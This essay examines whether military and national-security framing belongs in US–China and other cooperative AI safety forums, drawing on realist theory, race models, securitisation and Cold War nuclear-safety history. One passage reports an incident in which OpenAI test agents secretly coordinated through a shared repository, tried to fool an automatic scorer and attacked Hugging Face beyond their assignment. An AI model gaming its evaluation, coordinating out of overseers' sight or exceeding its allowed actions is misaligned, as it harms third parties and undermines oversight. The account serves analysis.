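# Whether Military and National-Security Framing Belongs in Cooperative AI Safety Forums

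## What the dispute is about: forums, framings and kinds of risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies and laboratories do much of this work on their own, but some harms would cross borders, so governments and researchers from different countries also meet to address them. The participants include rivals, above all the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems and regard AI as a source of national power. Armed forces use the same technology in logistics, intelligence, targeting and weapons, and could use it in commanding nuclear forces. People who organise and study the meetings disagree about whether these military uses belong on the agenda. They also disagree about what happens when participants frame AI safety as national security, that is, present it as a matter of threats from adversaries and judge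 every step by its effect on their own state's safety and power.

Civilian and military AI were discussed separately long before this dispute. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes three discussions of AI in largely separate expert communities. The military one began around 2009, when campaigners and academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and was taken up under a United Nations weapons convention in 2014. Debate about everyday civilian systems entered the mainstream around 2016. Politicians took up the most advanced general-purpose models only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

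Legislators have made much the same distinction. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions across its sample. Defence AI comes under separate rules, many of them unpublished. So when a safety summit leaves out military AI, its hosts may be following an old division of labour as much as making a choice. That division is becoming harder to maintain because the leading models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the US Department of Defense because it did not want the department to use its general-purpose model Claude for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman takes the quarrel as a sign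 that the separate communities may become less distinct.

### The kinds of forum

"Forum" here covers several kinds of meeting and organization. Summits bring together heads of government, ministers and company executives, usually for a day or two to agree on a public statement. The best-known series on AI safety began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Networks of AI safety institutes link the government bodies that test advanced models. Researchers also meet across borders at workshops and conferences that have no diplomatic purpose.

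Besides summits and laboratories, there are dialogues, which diplomats classify by who attends. Track 1 talks are between officials. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks (often written "Track II") involve only unofficial participants, according to an article in China-US Focus. Track 2 talks are common. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, counts 12 between China and the West, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

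Writers disagree about which track suits sensitive subjects. The China-US Focus article recommends Track 2 because unofficial participants can speak more flexibly, even on sensitive issues. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would use Track 2 for the less sensitive areas and leave the rest to governments. They seem to have different kinds of sensitivity in mind, both of which can apply to military AI. A topic may be politically awkward for an official to raise, which favours private experts, or it may involve technical information that a government wants to guard, which favours officials.

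### Accidents, misuse and structure

Whether rivals can work together on a danger depends a good deal on how the harm would come about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, began with the two categories analysts then used most. Accident risk is the risk that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses a system to do harm, such as by faking a video to disrupt an election or fitting a drone with software that lets it find its own targets. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and therefore to remedies such as better engineering or tighter restrictions on users.

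An incident in July 2026 shows what an accident can look like with current systems. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) could exploit flaws in software. The company intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Because of an oversight in the test's design, many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of that search, and its main aim seems to have been to learn how the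 scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools, which they call often unreliable, for much of the reading, so their account of the motive is less certain than the fact that the attack happened. OpenAI had not set out to attack Hugging Face, but for Hugging Face it was still a break-in. If the agents had broken into a ministry in a rival country, officials there would have had to work out, probably in a hurry, whether the break-in was a malfunction or an act of state.

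Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a category of their own, structural risk. Technology can make harm more likely by changing the situation in which people make decisions, even if every system works and nobody misuses one. Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and according to one much-debated interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. Their main AI example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after being attacked. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easy to track, a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario was.

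Competition can also cause what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles. Armed forces face the same pressure to put competition ahead of safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious accident risk but still expected the United States to build them if adversaries did and gained a speed advantage.

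Some of the three kinds of risk are harder for a forum to handle than others. Engineers from rival countries can compare methods of preventing accidents without discussing weapons. Rival delegations share the problem of misuse by terrorist groups, but if one side's intelligence service is responsible for the misuse, the other side has a grievance against it. Structural risk is the hardest to separate from military affairs because military competition so often creates the pressure behind it, and a forum that excludes military AI gives up much of its chance to address it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe nevertheless thought structural risk a promising subject for rivals, since all of them stand to gain from reducing a shared danger. That reasoning is weaker for a government that cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its rival.

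### "Safety" and "security"

English distinguishes safety from security, while many languages use one word for both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) explains that in engineering, safety means protection from unintentional harm and security means protection from intentional harm. Aviation safety, for example, deals with engine failure, while airport security deals with passengers carrying bombs. By these definitions, accident risk is a safety matter and misuse risk is a security matter, but one event can involve both, as when the Hugging Face incident was a safety failure at one company and a security breach at another.

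Chinese uses a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, including when discussing AI, as the advocacy group Center for AI Policy points out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). A translator has to choose one or write both. In the English version of a safety pledge, Chinese developers promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers think alike about catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the search for common ground but warned against overlooking how China views AI and its strategic importance. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, has a similar worry about Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase might refer to protecting users, but it might equally refer to protecting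 China's own technology industry and national security from foreigners.

Chinese writers can distinguish safety from security even though Chinese uses one word for both. Writing in *AI*, Sun and Zhang (2024), two scholars based in Beijing, propose dividing the agenda for talks with the United States into "technological safety" and "application security". The first covers faults such as algorithmic bias, weaknesses in models and loss of control over very capable systems. The second covers malicious use by non-state actors, unemployment caused by automation, and the militarisation of AI. An American negotiator who came to discuss "AI safety" might expect only the first group of topics and find that the agenda also included military uses and job losses.

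### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Should national security come into it?" sounds like one question about a forum. It is at least four:

- Are military uses of AI on the agenda?
- Are defence officials in the room?
- Do the organisers justify the forum by national security?
- Do participants discuss misuse by non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals?

A forum can combine the answers in almost any way. Sheehan, for example, wants the United States and China each to reduce AI risks purely because each believes its own national security requires it, whatever the other does. Yet he suggests non-military subjects, such as how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operator's control. Conversely, Schaake, in *AI and war*, wants governments to discuss AI on the battlefield, but she justifies this by the lives at stake and by humanitarian law, without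 appealing to any state's advantage over another.

The China-US Focus article observes that most participants in recent Track 2 dialogues on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry, and argues that this can narrow the conversation to geopolitics and national security. If that is right, the choice of participants can turn a meeting into a security forum even if organisers keep weapons off the agenda.

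Misuse by non-state actors causes the most confusion because it is a security topic on which rival states share an adversary. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that after President Trump met Xi in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Just before the summit, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) argued for such talks because neither government can contain this kind of misuse alone. Singer would still have each side withhold some information, including specialised biological knowledge that could itself increase the danger.

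Confusing the four questions makes it hard to learn from experience. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it achieved little. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a meeting about military applications. Singer describes an American team that wanted to discuss extreme risks in technical detail and a Chinese team that wanted the United States to lift its export controls. All three attribute the poor result to a mismatch, with one side sending technical experts and the other foreign-policy officials. Geneva therefore doesn't prove that military topics ruin safety talks, since the problem may have been who attended rather than what was on the agenda.

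### The four main positions

Some would keep military topics out of cooperative AI safety forums. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to stating this view in full. It proposes an international body to certify how well countries oversee civilian AI, and treats military arms control as desirable but slower. A short version of the plan, GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, expressly excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. The plan is for regulation, though, and applies to summits and dialogues only by extension.

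Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, wants discussions of AI safety to include binding rules on military use. The think tank Defense Priorities made the same demand after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that scientists study how adversaries with dangerous military AI could cooperate to avoid mutual destruction.

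Others prefer to give military AI a forum of its own. The main example is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). A commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, RSIS (2026), suggests that a further REAIM summit turn from declarations to practical limits on how armed forces adopt AI.

The remaining position is to admit only a narrow set of shared dangers. Kimmel would start official talks with the most tractable subjects, including nuclear risk, chemical and biological threats, and non-state actors. Sundeep Waslekar, whose proposal appears in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), would limit international rules to four extreme risks, one of which is cyber conflict that reaches nuclear command systems. Most of the risks on these lists involve misuse or accidents and would suit a civilian forum.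 Nuclear weapons are the one military subject that both Kimmel and Waslekar would include.

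## Why a national-security view puts rivalry ahead of shared accidents

The case for keeping military topics out of safety forums rests partly on the prediction that officials who treat AI as a matter of national security will worry more about a rival pulling ahead than about an accident that would hurt both countries. Nobody can test this directly, because the same government can't attend the same meeting under both framings. The prediction is instead supported by theories about how states behave, a mathematical model of a race, and the habits of security agencies.

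### Relative gains

Realist political scientists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce promises or protect the weak, a condition they call anarchy. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, concluded that a state in this position cannot consider only its own gains from a deal, because the partner may later turn its gains into power and use that power against the state. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would leave it much better off if the partner would gain even more.

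Grieco put the idea into a formula for how a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

Grieco held that a state minds a gap between its own payoff and another state's, at least to some degree, even when the two are allies.

As an invented example, suppose an AI accident would lower the payoff of each of two rivals by 10. There is no gap between them, so U is −10 for any k. Now suppose instead that one of them loses its technological lead, which lowers its payoff by 4 and raises the other's by 4. The gap is 8, so U for the government that lost its lead is −4 − 8k. A government that cares only about its own payoff (k = 0) fears the accident more. If k is above 0.75, it fears losing the lead more, although the accident would still do it two and a half times as much direct damage.

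The decision also depends on how likely officials think each outcome is. If a joint testing scheme would cut the chance of the accident by ten percentage points and raise the chance of losing the lead by ten, joining is worthwhile if k is below 0.75. If officials think the scheme would raise the chance of losing the lead by twenty points instead, they should join only if k is below 0.125. Two officials who care equally about relative position can therefore disagree about the same scheme because one has heard more about the rival's plans and the other more about how AI systems fail.

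Under the formula, some accidents are still worse than losing the lead. An accident that costs a state 10 and leaves its rival untouched gives U = −10 − 10k, which is worse at any value of k. A government that thinks this way therefore has good reason to make its own systems safe. But it undervalues protection against harm to both sides, and it would count an accident confined to the rival as a benefit. That makes this view a poor starting point for a forum meant to share methods of prevention.

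Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but thought Grieco too pessimistic. One objection was that Grieco neglected what happens if there is no deal. A state may hate an alliance that benefits its partner far more, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. The threat of a catastrophic accident could have the same effect. If the accident in the example cost each side 100 instead of 10, k would have to exceed 12 before losing the lead looked worse. The choice therefore depends heavily on how bad officials think an accident would be, and technical experts at a safety forum might change their minds about that.

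Lieshout also pointed out that the formula permits deals that Grieco's verbal rule forbids. Under the rule, a state should refuse an arrangement that gives it 25 and its partner 60. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 24.5 = 0.5, which is just enough for the state to accept.

All these examples have two players. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. A simple example shows why this may be. If a deal gives state A 3 and state B 5, and A compares itself only with B, its U is 3 − 2k, and it refuses once k passes 1.5. If there is also a state C that gets nothing, and A compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 2.5, its U is 3 + 0.5k. A then accepts whatever the value of k, because its lead over C is larger than its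 gap behind B.

Realists disputed the point. In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. Mosher later argued in *Relative Gains Concerns* (2003) that the many-states result depended on two inaccurate assumptions. More important for AI, Snidal himself acknowledged that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states are the central players. The United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI that talks between them come close to the two-player case. Concern about relative gains should hinder a summit with dozens of delegations less, at least on subjects where the other delegations can affect the outcome.

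### The security dilemma

Grieco's states worry about a partner's future intentions. But even when every government wants only to keep what it has, the steps one state takes to protect itself can often make others less safe, as Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's colonies. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat aimed at them. They tended to overlook that their own navy could already cut off Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

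The dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair will also find flaws in a rival's software, and an outside observer sees the same model in either case.

Jervis used Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to explain the obstacle to cooperation. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, yet each may leave for fear that somebody else will. A hunter who voices this fear gives the others more reason to expect him to leave. A delegation that talks about the other side's bad faith at a safety forum may have the same effect, whether or not its suspicions are sound.

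Preventing a shared accident looks like a Stag Hunt, since both sides do best if both take care. Concern for relative gains can turn it into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a player gets 4 if both cooperate, 3 for deserting a partner who cooperates, 2 if both desert, and 1 for cooperating alone. Grieco's formula adjusts each value by the gap between the two players, weighted by k. Mutual cooperation is still worth 4, because it leaves no gap, but deserting a cooperative partner is now worth 3 + 2k. Once k passes 0.5, that is more than 4, so each player does better by deserting even if it is certain that the other will cooperate.

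In Jervis's account, the fear of being left behind is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. States that could survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. American arguments about AI and China are similar. People who believe that the first country to build a very powerful system will dominate the rest can't accept much delay for safety.

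Officials can overlook cooperation when they set out their options. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer recommended building, though he admitted that if Russia built one too, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He considered what would follow if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Jervis says this omission strongly biased the analysis.

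Jervis thought cooperation was still possible under the security dilemma. It becomes more likely if working together brings larger gains, if being cheated does less harm, or if a breakdown hurts both sides more. Accidents fall under the last condition. A government that believes an unrestrained race would probably end in disaster has a selfish reason to avoid racing, and it can state that reason in the ordinary language of national security.

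### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how rivalry could cause an accident. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI works as intended with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

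In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team at safety level s trims its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s times e, but trimming also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The team keeps trimming until the gain and the added risk balance, at a safety level of μ/(en), or stays at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More enmity or more teams means less safety.

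For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

Halving enmity lowers the danger in every row of the table. Under ignorance and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 70%.

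The effect of information on safety is less intuitive. A team that learns it is weak may as well gamble, because it will probably lose and the risks it takes will probably never matter. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, where the leader must cut safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

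National-security framing corresponds most closely to a rise in enmity, e. Officials who say that a rival's success would be a catastrophe are setting e near 1, whether or not they have good grounds. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, which is roughly what a cooperative forum tries to do. But their result on information suggests a drawback to such a forum, because rival laboratories that meet and learn they are almost level may race harder.

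The model leaves out much that matters here. It has a single finish line and one possible disaster, while real companies release system after system and learn from small failures. It also has no way for a team to share a safety method that doesn't slow development. Forum participants mostly want to share such methods, which is different from revealing capability. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree to leave the race.

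A later model by Stafford and colleagues combines the security dilemma with features of patent races. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that they too found closely matched competitors especially dangerous. They also found that safety investment can raise overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

### Securitisation and talk of a race

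Enmity and k are fixed numbers in these models, but in politics people argue about them, sometimes successfully. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how such arguments succeed. Someone with standing declares that something of great value faces a threat to its existence, and asks for measures that ordinary rules would not allow. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue becomes a security issue. Buzan and his colleagues called this securitisation, and they generally preferred that societies deal with problems through normal politics.

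Securitisation can aim to protect something other than a state. A scientist who warns that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity is also attempting it, and governments could take the exceptional measures together. In the national-security version, the state is the thing to protect and the threat is usually a foreign power. An accident that nobody intended fits this view poorly, except as a reason to think the foreign power is careless.

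Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied the idea to American AI companies. Their early announcements emphasized benefits to all humanity, but later statements, including a newspaper article by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented AI as a contest in which either the United States or China would control the future. Werner thought this framing was almost the only way to win support from both American parties for large public investment. However, Chinese leaders could also hear the message meant for American politicians. If they believed that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would either try harder to catch up or try to stop everyone's progress, and either response would seem to confirm the American warnings.

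Werner's account of the companies' motives is plausible, but the claim about China is harder to establish. The United States also restricted sales of advanced chips to China during this period, and Beijing had good reason to react to that even without American talk of a "race". It is therefore difficult to say how much the rhetoric contributed to China's reaction. Werner agrees that AI is too powerful for the United States to let rivals have the advantage.

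Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised the same worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of a real race, such as cutting corners on safety, from those of talking about one. Even if no race is under way, such talk can discourage the slow, open discussion that safety needs, and it can help start a race. They urged AI researchers to offer other ways of describing the field's progress.

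In a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults, published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how the public responds to different messages about an AI arms race with China. One group saw an appeal to national rivalry, another saw a description of the dangers of an arms race, and a third saw an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race. The nationalist message did little to change their answers, but the message about danger reduced support for military investment. Many people saw no contradiction between investing and cooperating, and views on one were almost unrelated to views on the other.

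These results are some evidence against the simple view that talk of a race turns people against cooperation, but they are weak evidence about governments. Respondents read one short message, years before most of them had used a chatbot, while officials hear such messages every week from colleagues whose careers depend on taking them seriously. The finding about danger may be more useful to forum organisers, since it suggests that people who hear about a shared risk take it into account.

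### What security agencies look for and keep secret

Even officials who dislike race rhetoric work in organisations with established routines. Intelligence analysts commonly rate a threat by multiplying an adversary's capability by its intent. An accident involves no intent, so it scores zero however much damage it could do. An agency can add accidents to its list of threats, but someone has to decide to do so, and analysts who specialise in particular countries will keep reporting on those countries.

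Secrecy conflicts more directly with a forum's work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined what a government might fear from joint safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The research could make AI more capable in general, or help the rival in particular. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful. Tests of whether a model can help to build biological or nuclear weapons may reveal what the testers know about such weapons. A partner could also hide a back door in jointly built software. Bucknall and colleagues still found some subjects fairly safe to share, including methods for verifying that others are keeping an agreement. A government that applies one rule of secrecy to everything called "AI" will rule out cooperation on these subjects too.

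A dispute about code-breaking in December 2026 shows such secrecy unusually clearly. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the US government and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

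The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei adds that it was unclear whether all the companies complied, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) carried the NSA's denial of the reported pause.

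By then the companies had given their own account in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and that these weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser (2026) had argued the day before, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that attempts to break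 cryptography make it stronger.

Banks and ministries in many countries depend on the same mathematics, so a weakness in it is a danger they share. Yet the reported request was about keeping the research from China, and the companies' case for continuing was also partly about adversaries. Neither side publicly discussed warning foreign governments in private or working with them on the transition.

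The secrecy can also be explained without rivalry. Computer-security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until people have had time to repair it, because criminals could use them. The NSA also issued a public warning and specific advice on moving to the new standards, which anyone abroad can follow. So the government shared the remedy but withheld the method of attack, and a cooperative forum with no interest in military advantage might well have done the same.

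VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of the effort. If the report is right, a security agency has been doing some of the testing that safety advocates have long asked for. But safety institutes in other countries can't learn much from this testing while the government keeps even its reasons for rejecting a model secret.

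Historical research gives further reason to doubt that secrecy serves safety. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust it needs for cooperation abroad. In another, Ord points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He infers that AI developers who put off safety work until just before the decisive breakthrough would have very little time for it, because their rivals would be close behind. Secrecy may therefore deprive a government of the benefits of sharing without preserving its lead for long.

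### Security specialists who worried about accidents

A national-security view doesn't have to neglect accidents, since people who study war have long worried about them. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, including one that starts with a false alarm. They defined arms control to include any military cooperation that serves this interest, whether or not it reduces the number of weapons. American and Soviet officials later reached several such agreements.

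Schelling also saw that a government could exploit the fear of accidents. In a crisis, a leader can press the other side to back down by letting events drift towards a war that nobody would choose. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." It complicates the hope that a shared fear of accidents will bring rivals together, because the side that minds the risk less can use it to extract concessions.

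Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined the records of the American nuclear forces for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many close calls in organisations with every incentive to prevent them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone stopped them in time by driving towards the runway and flashing the car's lights. The figure was probably a bear, but the guard was expecting an enemy, as was reasonable that week, and mistook it for a saboteur.

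Sagan doubted that military organisations learn well from near-disasters. Backup systems can introduce new ways to fail, and officers have careers and reputations to protect, so they may report a near-disaster as evidence that the safeguards worked. His argument supports bringing military AI into a forum where outsiders can ask about accidents, but it also suggests that the officers who attend will be reluctant to answer.

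Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, brought this line of thought to AI in *Technology Roulette* (2018). American defence policy pursues technological superiority, and Danzig objected that superiority is not the same as security. Armed forces that adopt complex and poorly understood systems will sometimes lose control of them. Deterrence does nothing to prevent such accidents, and an accident in one country's laboratory or arsenal may harm everyone. Danzig wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents and to discuss them with opponents as well as allies. He made this case to the defence establishment on the ground that the United States would be less secure otherwise.

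## Nuclear weapons safety in the Cold War: rivals who shared accident prevention

Danzig's advice to discuss accidents with opponents had a precedent. From the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union took steps to keep an accident from starting a nuclear war, even as each built more weapons to use against the other. People who want military AI in safety forums cite this history as proof that rivals can cooperate on military accidents. Those who want it kept out can also cite this history, because naval officers and arms negotiators worked on these steps in separate, narrow channels, and the international bodies for nuclear power station safety excluded weapons.

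### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at its European allies' bases, in some cases with a single American sentry to guard them. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, quotes two fears from the records: "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons until there were plans to fit them with locks. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

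The device, called a permissive action link (PAL), keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the soldiers guarding the weapon do not have. The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones interrupt the warhead's arming circuits, shut down after a few wrong guesses, and sit so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have to take it apart to bypass them.

A permissive action link (PAL) is designed to prevent people who have a working weapon from using it without permission, while other devices stop a bomb from exploding if it falls out of an aircraft or burns. Unauthorized use is misuse by an insider for the country that owns the weapon, but it is closer to an accident for the country under attack, because the other government never intended it.

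The United States therefore had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the American locks, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He explained their purpose but kept the designs secret. Soviet engineers later built locks of their own. Soviet leaders had never trusted their officers with much independence and might have wanted locks anyway. It is hard to say how much the speech contributed, but the United States gave up almost nothing by discussing the locks publicly.

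Later American governments were less forthcoming. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that the Clinton administration had declined to share PAL technology with China in the early 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The Bush administration had the same worry about Pakistan after 2001. It gave Pakistan helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, but not PAL technology. Pakistani officers, in turn, feared that the Americans wanted to find out where the weapons were and how to disable them.

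### When help gives secrets away

Hostility alone can't explain this pattern. The Soviet Union of 1962 was far more dangerous to the United States than China was thirty years later, and Pakistan was formally an American ally. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposes that sharing depends on how complicated the safety technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

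A government can share a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, in a speech. The recipient's engineers can work out the rest without either side showing the other a weapon. By the 1990s, however, PALs had become so complicated that sharing them required engineers from both countries to work together. Hatz, summarising Ding's study, notes that each side then risks exposing sensitive information. The Americans would have to describe part of their warhead to explain how a modern PAL connects to it, and the recipient would have to describe its own warhead to make the device fit.

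Trust can make such work possible. American and Soviet weapons scientists got to know each other in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In the 1990s the United States helped Russia protect warheads during transport and guard its nuclear material. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began similar contacts in the mid-1990s, but these ended amid American accusations of spying.

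Ding's explanation rests on few cases, which also differed in other ways. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts what the United States may do for Pakistan's weapons, but it does not restrict help to China or Russia in the same way, because it recognises them as nuclear powers. Still, his account is more useful to forum organisers than a general rule about military subjects, because they can ask what the other side would need to learn and what each side would reveal in teaching it.

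Some AI safety measures would be easier for rivals to share than others. The principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is simple enough for a joint statement, and the American and Chinese presidents made one in 2024. "Permissive action links for AI", whose feasibility Ding considers, would be much harder to share. A lock that stopped people from running a model without permission would probably sit in the chips or in the software around the model, so engineers from both countries would have to examine technology that their companies and governments now guard closely.

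### The 1971 agreement on accidents

The first formal arrangement between the superpowers was the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for use in emergencies. Both governments had included the idea in rival disarmament proposals at the United Nations and at an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), these proposals made little progress until the two countries moved the matter into private talks. They signed the hotline agreement in June 1963.

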